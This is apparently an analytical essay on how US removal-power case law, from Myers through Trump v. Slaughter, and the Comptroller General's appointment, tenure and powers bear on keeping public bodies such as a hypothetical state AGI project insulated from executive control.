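# Placing public bodies outside executive control: legislative, quasi-private, contractor and treaty forms

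## Why legal form matters now that the president can dismiss agency heads

Legislatures sometimes want a public task done at a distance from the head of government, and they have created audit offices, central banks, trusts, regulators and state laboratories for that reason. Each body's legal form determines who appoints its head, who may dismiss that head and who funds it. In the United States, the usual form since 1887 has been the independent commission, whose members the president could dismiss only for reasons set by statute, such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ended that arrangement for the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. In American constitutional law, this means the power to carry out the law, which includes making binding rules, enforcing them and suing on the government's behalf. Anyone who wants to keep a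 public body out of one official's control now has to consider the other legal forms more closely.

The question could arise, for example, for an AGI project, meaning a state-run or state-directed effort to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). Suppose the head of government tells the project's director to use the system to search the private messages of opposition politicians, and the director refuses. What happens next depends on how many ways the head of government has to get the search done without the director's agreement.

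### Six channels of control

A channel of control is a way to make a body do what an executive wants, and six matter here. The order to the director is an attempt at *direction*, which covers telling a body what to do and requiring it to get its plans approved in advance. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs has long reviewed the major draft rules of executive departments. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in his concurrence in *Slaughter* that the president had extended this review to many independent agencies before the Court ruled.

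When a president fails to direct an agency, the obvious next step is to remove its heads. President Trump did so in March 2025, when he dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices. Removal at will means dismissal for any reason or none, while for-cause protection is a statutory rule that limits dismissal to stated reasons.

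*Appointment* then puts a more willing successor in place. It can also work without a dismissal. On the first day of his second term, Trump used his statutory power to name a different sitting commissioner as chair of the FTC, and the previous chair followed custom by resigning her seat a few weeks later. An executive who can also dismiss officials does not have to wait for such vacancies, although the Senate may still reject a nominee.

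The White House can use *money* to put pressure on a director who is still in post. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, observed that the White House budget office can often influence an agency's policies through the budget process, whatever the law says about dismissal. This pressure would quickly affect a project that needs large amounts of computing hardware and electricity.

*Custody of assets* concerns who physically holds what the body needs for its work. Congress first legislated on this in 1789, when it created the Department of Foreign Affairs and specified who would take charge of its books and records if the president removed the secretary. An AGI project's equivalent is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model, so a director could remain in office and still lose control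 of the system.

*Abolition* ends the body or moves its work elsewhere. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a briefing by the US Congressional Research Service, lists abolishing an agency, or breaking it up and giving its powers to others, among the options Congress retains. A president whose party holds both chambers might persuade them to do this to a project whose leaders won't cooperate.

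Sotomayor's dissent gives a reason to doubt that the loss of for-cause protection is bearable, even though that protection closes only the second of these routes, dismissal. Several of the other safeguards depended on it. The FTC statute allows no more than three of the five commissioners to come from one party and gives each a seven-year term, and both rules were meant to keep the commission steady through changes of president. A president who can dismiss commissioners at will can defeat the party rule by firing everyone from the other party, and can end a seven-year term whenever he likes.

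### From Myers to Seila Law

The Constitution sets out how officers of the United States are appointed, but the only means of removal it mentions is impeachment. The president nominates principal officers, such as department heads and FTC commissioners, and the Senate must confirm them. Inferior officers work under a principal officer, and Congress may let the president alone, a department head or a court appoint them. Most of the argument over dismissal has been about principal officers, and it has depended on what one can infer from the sentence that vests "the executive Power" in a president.

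*Myers v. United States* (1926) arose from an 1876 statute that required the Senate's consent to appoint or remove a postmaster. President Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without asking the Senate, and Myers sued for his back pay and lost. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, reasoned that a president cannot execute the laws alone, so he must choose people to act for him and must be able to dismiss those for whom he can no longer answer. This reasoning was broader than the dispute, which concerned a statute that gave the Senate a share in the decision to dismiss but did not list permissible causes for dismissal.

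Nine years later, the Court considered a statute that allowed the president to dismiss FTC commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner two years into a seven-year term, in a one-line letter that gave no reason. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the justices ruled unanimously against Roosevelt without overruling *Myers*. They held that the FTC's work was mainly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", that the agency assisted Congress and the courts, and that it exercised no part of the executive power.

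That description understated the FTC's executive role even in 1935, since the commission already investigated companies and brought charges against them. Congress nonetheless took the ruling as permission and created dozens of similar bodies. According to Gorsuch, it also gave them more power than it might have otherwise, because it thought presidents could not easily control how the agencies used it. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court upheld for-cause protection for a special prosecutor of senior officials, whom it classed as an inferior officer. It conceded in passing, however, that the FTC's 1935 powers would now count as executive "at least to some degree." The result in *Humphrey's Executor* still stood after that, but no longer on its original reasoning.

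The Supreme Court retreated in stages from allowing Congress to protect officials from dismissal. In 2010 it struck down a double layer of protection at the regulator of company auditors. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it held that Congress also could not bar the president from dismissing an agency's single director without cause. The Congressional Research Service summarises what survived as two exceptions: expert commissions with several members and no substantial executive power, and inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested in *Seila Law* that Congress could fix the problem by turning the bureau into a commission with several members, but the opinion he wrote six years later made that remedy useless.

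### Trump v. Slaughter

In early 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no neglect or malfeasance, and told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and a district judge barred interference with her work as a commissioner because *Humphrey's Executor* concerned the same agency and the same removal provision. The appeals court refused to suspend that order. The Supreme Court suspended it, took the case before the appeals court had decided it, and ruled for the president by six votes to three.

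Roberts begins with the framers' choice of a single president in 1787, when most states had governors who could act only with a council's consent. The framers wanted one person whom the public could blame. Roberts argues that officers below the president are his assistants and use his power, so if he cannot dismiss them, he no longer controls that power and the public no longer knows whom to hold responsible. He finds confirmation in the First Congress, whose draft of the Foreign Affairs bill said that the president could remove the secretary. Members struck the phrase out because it implied that the power came from Congress, and replaced it with a clause about books and records that took the power for granted. Roberts reads this as a settled view that the Constitution gives the president the removal power and that Congress may not reduce it.

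He then applied the rule to the FTC and found the case easy. The commission makes rules with the force of law, for example on what counts as an unfair or deceptive practice. It enforces its statutes and rules in proceedings before its own officials, and can issue an order against a company, with penalties for disobeying it, before any court has considered the matter. It also files civil suits in federal court on behalf of the United States; one against Amazon ended in September 2025 with a judgment of $2.5 billion. The Court considers each of these powers executive. Under the opinion's general test, an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. The Court kept only one remark from *Humphrey's Executor*, that an agency with no part of the executive power need not come under the rule, and overruled anything else that might be left of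 the decision.

Sotomayor, writing also for Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued mainly that the Constitution leaves this question to Congress and the president. The text gives Congress the power to create offices and does not mention dismissal. In her account, the House debated in 1789 whether the president needed the Senate's agreement to remove an officer, but no version of the bill addressed whether Congress could limit the grounds for removal. More than a dozen presidents had since worked with protected commissions, and none had vetoed a bill creating one. A good deal of scholarship supports her account of the 1789 debate, including work by Saikrishna Prakash, who is broadly sympathetic to presidential removal. The disagreement makes no difference to anyone designing a public body today, because the majority's reading is the law.

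What happens to an agency's powers after such a ruling matters at least as much as the ruling itself. In earlier cases of this kind, the Court struck out the protection against dismissal and left the rest of the statute standing, a practice Roberts mentioned in a footnote. Gorsuch pointed out that Congress gave the commissions great power on the understanding that presidents would not control it, and now presidents do. Congress can take the power back only by passing a statute, which a president will want to veto, so it may need two-thirds of both chambers to recover what a bare majority gave away. A statute that put an AGI project under a protected director would run the same risk. If a court struck out the protection and left the rest, the project would keep its computers, budget and legal powers, and the president could dismiss its director at will.

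Congress still has some tools that do not depend on restricting dismissal. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, and suggests two that suit a commission. A quorum rule stops a body from acting when too few members are in post, so a president who removes most of the members also leaves the body unable to act. A supermajority rule on a board with a fixed party balance means that at least one member of the minority must agree before the board can act. Both rules are better at preventing action than at securing it, and the briefing warns that they may leave an agency slow or unable to act. For an AGI project, that obstacle might be worthwhile for some decisions, such as whether to release or copy the model, and ruinous for others, such as how to respond to a security breach.

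### What the opinion leaves open

The Court said in *Slaughter* that the FTC lay so far inside executive power that it did not need to mark the boundary, and it mentioned several kinds of body that might lie outside. None of these bodies was before the Court, so it did not hold that any of them is safe, and a future majority could read each of these passages narrowly without overruling anything. Most of the passages are also in a part of the opinion that Justice Clarence Thomas declined to join, which therefore has five votes.

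Bodies that help Congress do its own work have the strongest legal basis. If Congress wishes to establish independent agencies to assist it with its functions, the Supreme Court wrote, "it may do so", provided that it does not foist them upon the president. The opinion cites *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a campaign-finance case, for the dividing line. In that case the Court distinguished powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which merely aid the legislature, from the discretionary power to go to court for a remedy, which belongs to the executive. A body that inspected an AGI project, tested its models and reported to Congress would be using investigative powers. If it could also fine or sue a private AI company, it would have executive power.

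The Court observed that not every office Congress creates carries executive or even sovereign power. Its examples were the Boy Scouts of America, the Society of American Florists and Ornamental Horticulturalists, and Georgetown University, which all have congressional charters but cannot give binding orders to outsiders. The passage helps a research institution more than a regulator. Training and studying a model does not, on its face, execute the law against anybody, which supports a respectable argument that the work is not executive. But the Court declined to say where executive power ends, and a state laboratory with a model that the president badly wants is very different from a florists' society. Government lawyers would have plenty of room to argue that so large a public undertaking is executive by nature.

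Functions that the country has traditionally handled outside the executive branch also "may not be encompassed" by the rule in *Myers*. The Court's example was the Federal Reserve, so far as it follows the First and Second Banks of the United States. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court left the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors in place. Sotomayor asked how closely a body must resemble the old banks, and what happens when Congress adds a new function to a body that has a historical precedent. The majority did not answer. An AGI project has no precedent from the 1790s, so this possible exception is of little use to it unless it can be attached to an institution that has one.

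The Court also did not decide whether the president can dismiss judges on tribunals such as the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims, which Congress created outside Article III, the part of the Constitution that gives ordinary federal judges tenure for life. The government's lawyer had said at argument that they raised different questions. Erwin Chemerinsky, dean of Berkeley's law school, predicts in *A President Unbound* (2026) that bankruptcy and magistrate judges will keep their protection, because they are adjuncts of the district courts and exercise no executive power. He is less sure about the administrative law judges who hear cases inside agencies. Sotomayor's objection applies most strongly to them, because the majority classed in-house adjudication as executive, and it is unclear what would exempt officials who do little else.

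### Inferior officers since Slaughter

The opinion does not discuss inferior officers directly, although most senior staff at a large public laboratory would probably be inferior officers or ordinary employees. The old authority on removing inferior officers is *United States v. Perkins* (1886), which held that when Congress lets a department head appoint an inferior officer, it may also restrict that officer's removal. In that case, the Navy had tried to save money by discharging a cadet engineer without the examination or court-martial that the statute required.

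The first ruling on whether *Perkins* remains good law came within about a month. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) describes the case of Mary Comans, chief financial officer of the federal disaster agency, whom the administration fired in February 2025. She had supervised some 450 people and a budget of about $45 billion. Government lawyers argued that *Slaughter*'s reasoning applies to every officer with executive power, and that *Perkins* covers only those with limited duties and no role in policy. Judge Michael Nachmanoff, of the federal district court in eastern Virginia, disagreed. He asked whether the restriction impeded the president in his constitutional duty and answered with "a clear 'no.'" He doubted that Comans was an officer, because an officer must have "significant authority" under federal law and much of her work was internal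 management, but he held that Congress could protect her either way.

The Merit Systems Protection Board, the tribunal that hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, has reached the opposite conclusion. Baker and colleagues report that its two remaining members, whom the president can now dismiss at will, decided that Article II leaves them no jurisdiction over the removal of anyone an agency can characterise as an inferior officer. Comans could go to a district court instead of the board only because the administration had relied on the Constitution alone and not on the civil-service statute. Someone dismissed on other grounds might have to begin before the board. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test of presidential power* reported in August 2026 that the president's effort to fire two immigration judges would go before a federal appeals court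 that autumn.

Commentators disagree about how far the older cases still apply. Chemerinsky thinks that *Slaughter* effectively overruled *Morrison* as well as *Humphrey's Executor*, while Baker and colleagues point out that the majority relied on *Morrison* and *Myers*, both of which accept limits on the removal of inferior officers. Baker and colleagues describe the decision more accurately, but Chemerinsky's view may better predict later rulings. Roberts quoted with approval James Madison's description of a chain of dependence running from the president down to the "lowest officers", and protecting a subordinate from removal breaks that chain.

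Even if *Perkins* stands, it gives an AGI project limited protection. Baker and colleagues defend the rule on the ground that an inferior officer always has a superior who can override the decision and whom the president can dismiss. On this argument, the protection is constitutional because the officer lacks the final say, which is what matters most for independence. A protected head of security who refused to copy the model weights would keep her job, but her superior could lawfully give the task to someone else. Protections for lower-level staff are not permanently fixed by statute either. Gorsuch noted that a 2026 rule moved tens of thousands of additional posts, in independent as well as executive agencies, into a category exempt from the ordinary civil-service safeguards.

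## The Comptroller General: how the head of Congress's audit office is chosen, kept and replaced

*Slaughter* left Congress free to create independent agencies to help with its own work. One of the largest it already has is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending and has nearly 3,000 employees and a budget of more than $900 million, according to WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*. GAO is a legislative-branch agency, so it serves Congress and lies outside the executive branch. The president cannot dismiss its head, the Comptroller General, at all, which is stronger protection than FTC commissioners ever had. But the president still nominates the Comptroller General, and on 16 November 2026 President Trump nominated a senior official from his own budget office, which GAO had repeatedly found to be withholding money unlawfully.

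### Appointment

Congress created GAO in 1921. It had tried a year earlier, but President Wilson vetoed that bill because it let Congress dismiss the Comptroller General and gave the president no part in the decision. The rules are now in sections 702 and 703 of title 31 of the US Code, and a 1980 amendment added a congressional commission to the start of the selection process.

National Taxpayers Union's *Selecting the Next Comptroller General* lists the commission's ten members: the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate (by custom the majority party's longest-serving senator), the majority and minority leaders of both chambers, and the chairs and senior minority members of the two committees that oversee government operations. The commission recommends at least three people, and the president may ask for more names before making a nomination, which the Senate can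 confirm by a simple majority.

A party that controls both chambers holds six of the ten seats. If each party controls one chamber, the seats split five to five. The statute does not expressly require the six to win support from any of the other four. If the president belongs to the same party, that party can supply the list, the nominee and the votes to confirm.

The first three vacancies were filled more smoothly than this arithmetic would suggest. Krawzak (2026), in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*, recounts that in 1981 the commission sent President Reagan eight names, from which he chose Charles Bowsher. When Bowsher's term ended in 1996, the members interviewed candidates for months but could not agree, so each party sent President Clinton its own list. Clinton nominated David Walker, who was on both parties' lists and Clinton's own. After Walker resigned in 2008,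 the members interviewed some 20 people over two years and again could not agree. President Obama nominated Gene Dodaro, a career GAO official on the Democratic list, and passed over another candidate on that list whom Republicans considered too partisan. Walker pointed out in The Hill that the Senate had confirmed the last three Comptrollers General by unanimous consent.

### Tenure and removal

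A Comptroller General is limited to one fifteen-year term, so he has no reason to court the president for reappointment. A lifetime annuity, available if he completes the term, also gives him less reason to worry about his next job. The National Academy of Public Administration studied the annuity and concluded that it contributes to independence but is not necessary for it.

Congress can remove the Comptroller General by impeachment or by joint resolution. A joint resolution requires notice, an opportunity for a hearing, and one of the causes in the statute: permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, or a felony or conduct involving moral turpitude. Congress decides whether a cause exists, whereas under the FTC statute, which lists several of the same causes, the president decided. The resolution goes to the president like a bill, so the number of votes it needs depends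 on whether he signs it. The following figures assume that every seat is filled and every member votes.

| Route | House | Senate | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint resolution that the president signs | 218 | 51, after 60 to end debate under the usual rules | Must agree |
| Joint resolution over a veto | 290 | 67 | Opposed |
| Impeachment and conviction | 218 | 67 | No role |

To remove a Comptroller General, a president needs both chambers to act and would normally need 60 senators to end debate. A president can keep one in office with the support of only 34 senators, which is enough to sustain a veto and to prevent a conviction. Congress has never removed a Comptroller General.

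The president has no part in choosing a temporary head either. Christie Wentworth, a former GAO lawyer, explains in *The changing of GAO's guard*, published by the government ethics group CREW, that the statute on temporary appointments in the executive branch does not apply to GAO. Instead, the outgoing Comptroller General designates a GAO officer or employee. When Dodaro's term ended on 29 December 2025, he handed the agency to Orice Williams Brown, its chief operating officer, who had worked there for more than thirty years. It is less clear who would take over if Brown left before the Senate confirmed a new Comptroller General, and CREW has asked GAO to publish its order of succession.

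### Direction, money, abolition and custody

GAO works on requests from congressional committees and on tasks set by statute, so a president has no formal way to direct it. He also has little influence over its funding. By law, he must include the legislative branch's budget request in his own budget unchanged, and legislative-branch officials control the rate at which GAO spends its appropriation. The threat to its funding comes from Congress, where the House Appropriations Committee proposed a cut of about half in 2025. Congress did not adopt it. Abolishing GAO would require a statute, so Russell Vought, who directs the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), cannot close it, though he has said it "shouldn't exist".

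GAO's dependence on records held by the executive departments is a more serious weakness. A president who tells those departments to refuse GAO's requests can obstruct its work without touching its staff or budget.

### Access to records

Agencies must by law give the Comptroller General the records he needs for an audit. If an agency refuses, he can write formally to its head, wait 20 days, report the refusal to Congress and the president, wait another 20 days and then sue. He can subpoena some records from contractors and other private parties, but not from agencies.

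The statute also lets the president prevent a suit for records of an activity by designating that activity as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Either the president or the budget director can block a suit for records of internal deliberations by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations. An administration could plausibly describe much of a state AGI project as intelligence work, so GAO's ordinary rights of access would be a poor basis for inspecting one.

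GAO's main attempt to enforce these rights in court failed. In 2001 two Democratic congressmen asked it to find out whom Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force had met and what the meetings had cost. Cheney refused to hand over the records, and Walker sued him in February 2002. That December, in *Walker v. Cheney*, Judge John Bates dismissed the case without deciding whether GAO had a right to the documents. He held that Walker lacked standing to sue, because Walker had not suffered the personal, concrete injury that federal courts require of a plaintiff, and neither chamber of Congress nor any committee had authorised the suit or subpoenaed the records. Walker did not appeal.

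In 2017 Congress amended the statute to expressly authorise suits for records and told courts to treat the authorisation as continuing. This resolves the judge's point about authority but may not resolve his point about injury. An agency that refuses a request today can therefore still expect a long argument over whether the court should hear the case.

The second Trump administration has been unusually open about limiting its cooperation with GAO. CREW quotes OMB's general counsel, Mark Paoletta, as telling GAO that OMB would help with investigations only if they did not "unduly impede" its ability to carry out the president's agenda. This lets the body under audit decide which audits may proceed. OMB has also argued more broadly, as Roll Call reported before Dodaro left, that a legislative-branch office has no authority over the executive. GAO can publicise a refusal, and Congress can withhold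 money or issue a subpoena, but either step by Congress needs a majority willing to confront the president.

### Impoundment findings

GAO's dispute with OMB is mostly about impoundment, an executive's refusal or delay in spending money the legislature has appropriated. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president may ask Congress to cancel spending and may hold the money for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not agree, the president must release the money. GAO reports on whether the president has complied, and the Act lets the Comptroller General sue for release of the funds, using lawyers he chooses. Comptroller General Elmer Staats sued in 1975 over housing funds, and the case ended without a ruling after the administration released the money.

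By the beginning of December 2026, GAO had identified 12 violations by OMB since Trump's return to office, according to a Federal News Network count cited in *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (IBTimes UK, 2026). One of the latest concerned a "pocket rescission", in which the president asks Congress to cancel funds so near the end of the financial year that they expire while Congress is still considering the request. *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (Krawzak, 2026) reports that in September 2026 GAO found it illegal to cancel $810 million this way. Vought replied that GAO had become "hyper partisan" and that its legal views depended on whether a Democrat was president. The record doesn't support this very well, since GAO also raised legal problems with health-insurance payments under Obama and student-loan forgiveness under Biden, as the law professor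 Matthew Lawrence notes in *Is the GAO the Next Battlefield* (2026).

These findings do not oblige an agency to release money. Only a court can do that, and the Supreme Court has made it harder for anyone except GAO to sue. On 26 September 2025, in *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition*, it let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion in foreign aid that nonprofit groups had sued to release. The unsigned order found that the government had shown enough, at that early stage, to suggest that the Impoundment Control Act barred the groups' suit. Lawrence says the order suggests that only GAO can sue in certain cases, which is more careful than politicians' frequent description of it as giving GAO the sole right to sue. The Court said the order was not a final decision on the merits, but private groups have little reason to expect a better result next time, so the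 Comptroller General's willingness to sue now matters more.

GAO had still not sued when Trump chose his nominee, although members of both parties wanted it to. One reason for hesitation is that the Act requires the Comptroller General to file an explanation with Congress and then wait 25 days of session before suing. If the president withholds money at the end of August, the wait uses up most or all of the time before the money expires on 30 September. A suit would also let the administration revive the standing argument from *Walker v. Cheney*, and argue from *Buckley* that an agent of Congress may not ask a court to enforce the law. If GAO lost on either point, it could lose the power to sue altogether. These are good reasons for caution, though they do not establish why GAO did not sue. Not suing also has a drawback, since it has left OMB with little to fear from a thirteenth finding.

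### The Ueland nomination

In December 2025 the leaders of both parties seemed ready to use the commission. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate committee that handles the nomination, said it would be a mistake to choose somebody "real active in political processes" (Morley 2025, *Lawmakers Launch Bipartisan Process to Select New GAO Head*). The commission did not meet in the following months. In November 2026 Republicans lost control of Congress, effective the following January, and the process suddenly sped up.

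Krawzak reports that on 11 November Paul's staff asked Democratic offices for names by eight o'clock the next morning. On 12 November Paul announced a hearing for an unidentified "nominee to be Comptroller General". Four days later Trump nominated Eric Ueland, who worked under Vought as OMB's deputy director for management. According to RedState's *Schumer Melts Down After Trump Ignores Democrats, Makes Long-Awaited Move* (2026), a conservative commentary that cites Roll Call, the commission's six Republicans had sent the White House the names of three people, a medical-equipment executive, a longtime congressional aide and Ueland.

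Republicans who defend the process have a reasonable case based on the law's wording. The statute calls for at least three names, and the president received three from a majority of the commission's members. It does not expressly require both parties to agree on the names, and in two of the three earlier vacancies the parties sent separate lists. Paul said Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and only had to submit their own list. Senator James Lankford, a Republican who supports Ueland, thought the White House "seemed to have followed the letter of the law" but was less certain about its spirit, according to FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*.

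The critics reply that the statute gives the task to a commission, not to six members sending in names. Dodaro and Walker, the two most recent comptrollers general, wrote that the law requires the commission to develop its list jointly. In the earlier vacancies, the members had at least met, interviewed people and tried to agree before they split. Senator Lisa Murkowski, a Republican, told the New York Times that the commission had not met once and that senators were ignoring their own law, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Last-Minute Scramble Sparks GOP Fury*. Talking Points Memo's *Dems Warn Trump Is Trying To ‘Ram Through’ His Ally* notes that the press had named Ueland, OMB's likely candidate, as a possible choice in October, weeks before Paul's staff asked Democrats for suggestions.

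The critics have the better reading of the law, which creates a commission and gives both parties seats on it. But the Senate is the only body likely to enforce that procedure, so it will probably go unenforced if a majority of senators cares more about confirming the nominee. Max Stier, who heads the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve government, said that opponents were not considering a lawsuit and wanted the Senate to vote no.

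Ueland has long experience in Congress, including four years as the Republican staff director of the Senate Budget Committee. At his hearing on 19 November, he said that he would not be "a plant, a stooge, a lackey for anybody". He also said that he disagreed with Vought about whether GAO should exist, and acknowledged that he had avoided reading GAO's impoundment reports, saying he did not want to prejudge its work. The Comptroller General decides whether to take legal questions about withheld funds to court, but IBTimes UK reports that in written answers Ueland described himself as "not conversant" with those questions and suggested that Congress or the courts should clarify them.

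The Senate committee approved Eric Ueland's nomination on 1 December by eight votes to seven, with every Republican in favour and every Democrat against, according to FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*. The day before, 540 former GAO employees had published a letter opposing the nomination. They warned that Congress could easily dismiss even GAO's best evidence if one party regarded its leadership as partisan.

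At the start of December the nomination was awaiting a vote in the full Senate. Republicans have been confirming nominees in large groups, but Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, refused to let them include Ueland, and was still blocking a group vote after the committee acted (Heckman 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*). Ueland therefore needs floor time of his own in the last weeks of the session. John Curtis, a Republican who had also had doubts, decided to vote for him after receiving assurances about GAO's independence, according to Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’*. Murkowski and Susan Collins had criticised the nomination and had not changed their minds. The Republicans also lose a vote in mid-December, when Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, takes over an Ohio seat early.

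If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the nomination lapses. Trump could nominate Ueland again, but a Democratic Senate would be unlikely to confirm him, and the same law would give Democrats six of the commission's ten seats. Trump could refuse to nominate anyone they recommended. Brown would then remain acting head, possibly for years, as Dodaro did after 2008. GAO issued its September 2026 finding on the $810 million while she was in charge, so the vacancy has not stopped it from criticising the president. But Lawrence warns that an administration set on confrontation might reject an acting head's authority and tell agencies to ignore her requests, and that it might be hard to find anyone with standing to challenge this.

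### Long tenure protects whoever is installed

The rules that kept Trump from dismissing Dodaro would protect Ueland from the next Congress. If the Senate confirmed him in December 2026, his term would run until the end of 2041. Democrats could not remove him by joint resolution before January 2029 unless Trump signed it or two-thirds of each chamber overrode his veto. The budget analyst Bobby Kogan, cited in Talking Points Memo's *GAOing Very Strongly* (2026), notes that Democrats could remove Ueland in 2029 if they then held the presidency and both chambers. They would still have to allege one of the causes in the statute, and either win sixty votes in the Senate or change its rules on debate.

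A Comptroller General who sympathised with the president could quietly help him in the meantime by declining to sue, giving awkward investigations few staff, or accepting an agency's excuses for withholding records. It would be hard to prove that any of these choices amounted to neglect of duty. Being independent of later presidents does not make him independent of the one who chose him, whose views he might share for fifteen years without receiving any instructions.

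The same problem would be worse for an AGI project. If a president could install a loyal inspector for fifteen years, that inspector might serve through the whole period when the technology mattered most. Shortening the term would limit the damage from a bad appointment, but it would also give each president more opportunities to make one. It seems better to change how the inspector gets the job.

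Congress has already done this for the Architect of the Capitol, who looks after its buildings. The president used to nominate the Architect from a congressional commission's recommendations, much as he does the Comptroller General (Brudnick, 2024, *Legislative Branch Agency Appointments*). After the White House dismissed an Architect in February 2023, following a critical inspector general's report, Congress gave both appointment and removal to a commission of twelve of its own members. One important improvement on GAO's commission is that each party always has six seats, whichever controls the two chambers, so the seven votes needed for a decision must include at least one from each party.

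The Constitution makes it harder to do the same for GAO, because Congress cannot itself appoint an officer with significant federal authority. Brudnick notes that changing who appoints the head of a legislative-branch agency might therefore require changing that head's powers. For GAO, the obvious power to give up would be the right to sue over impoundment. That right matters a good deal after the Supreme Court's 2025 order, though no Comptroller General has used it since 1975. An inspector of an AGI project would lose less by giving up the right to sue, because the inspector could work without suing anyone. Congress could then make the appointment, and the president would have no say in it.

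## What an agency of Congress may not do: Bowsher v. Synar

The Comptroller General can defy a president partly because he has little power over anyone. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let him decide how much federal spending to cut. The case sets the main limit on what Congress can ask of its own agencies, and it would apply to any technical body Congress created to monitor an AGI project.

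### The 1985 deficit law

In December 1985, President Reagan signed the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act, usually called Gramm-Rudman-Hollings after its Senate sponsors. It set a maximum federal deficit for each financial year from 1986 to 1991, falling to zero in 1991. If the expected deficit exceeded the maximum by more than a set margin, the Act required across-the-board cuts, half from defence and half from other programmes. Some programmes were exempt.

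The directors of OMB and of the Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for Congress, each estimated the deficit and calculated the cuts programme by programme. They sent a joint report to the Comptroller General. He had to give their figures "due regard" but used his own judgment, and sent the president a report explaining where he differed from them. The president then had to order exactly the cuts in that report. Congress had a short period to find the savings elsewhere before the order took effect.

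The House had insisted on the Comptroller General's role because it expected OMB's figures to favour the president. Legislatures often face this difficulty with technical subjects, where the executive has most of the information. Legislators want someone they trust to check it, and they want the result to have consequences.

Congressman Mike Synar, who had voted against the Act, sued within hours of its signing. A union of Treasury employees filed a similar suit, and its members had standing because the Act had suspended increases in their benefits.

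### Removal by Congress

Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for five justices, first considered who could dismiss the Comptroller General. The Constitution lets Congress use impeachment to remove officers who carry out the laws, and Burger held that Congress may not give itself any other way to remove them. An official has to please whoever can dismiss him, regardless of who appointed him. If Congress could remove an official for applying a statute in a way it disliked, it would control how the statute was applied without passing a new one.

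The 1921 statute that created GAO let Congress remove the Comptroller General for listed causes, but Burger thought that words such as "inefficiency" were broad enough to cover almost any disagreement. Defenders of the 1985 Act said that the deficit report was mechanical work. Burger answered that the Comptroller General had to interpret the Act and make judgments about facts, as officials who execute a law normally do, and that his conclusions bound the president.

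Justice Byron White, dissenting, found the danger unrealistic. He thought that if the president objected, removal by joint resolution would be harder than impeachment. Congress had never used the power, and Justice John Paul Stevens, who agreed with the majority's result, saw no evidence that it had ever threatened to use it over policy. Burger replied that the power, like impeachment, did not lose its force through disuse, and that judges should not have to assess whether an official is on good terms with Congress.

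White described the office more accurately than Burger did, since no Comptroller General has behaved as though Congress might soon dismiss him. But Burger's test is easier to apply, because a court can read a removal clause more reliably than it can measure political pressure.

Stevens reached the same result without relying on removal. He called the Comptroller General an agent of Congress because of the work he does, noting that four of the five investigative duties in the statute are expressly for Congress's benefit. He also doubted that the label "executive" settled the question, since a fallback procedure in the same Act gave much the same decision to Congress itself. He objected that the Comptroller General's report made policy binding on the whole country. Congress can make such policy only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president, and it cannot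 give that power to one of its agents.

If the problem is Congress's power to remove the official, Congress might solve it by giving up that power. On Stevens's view this might not be enough, because an official who spends most of his time working for Congress would still be its agent.

### How Congress repaired the law

The Act's drafters had written the reserve procedure because they expected a challenge. Under it, the two budget directors sent their figures to a special joint committee, which had five days to turn them into a joint resolution. Both chambers then had to vote on the resolution without amendments, and the president had to sign it for the cuts to take effect. The Court delayed the effect of its judgment for up to 60 days so that Congress could use this procedure, and Congress passed a resolution confirming the $11.7 billion of cuts already under way for 1986.

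In 1987 Congress restored the automatic cuts and gave the final calculation to OMB. The Comptroller General now reported afterwards on whether the president had complied. This arrangement was lawful, but it relied on figures from the office that the House had originally distrusted.

The reserve procedure also affected what the Court struck down. The Act's defenders had asked the justices to keep the Comptroller General's new budget power and strike down the 1921 provision that let Congress remove him. Justice Harry Blackmun, the other dissenter, agreed. The majority warned that this might make the Comptroller General subservient to the president, but said the reserve procedure made it unnecessary to decide the question. He therefore lost the budget power and kept his protection from removal by the president, the reverse of what happened to the agency heads in the cases leading to *Slaughter*.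 A statute creating an inspector for an AGI project could state that, if a court finds the inspector's power and protection incompatible, the court should strike down the power.

### The rule and three harder cases

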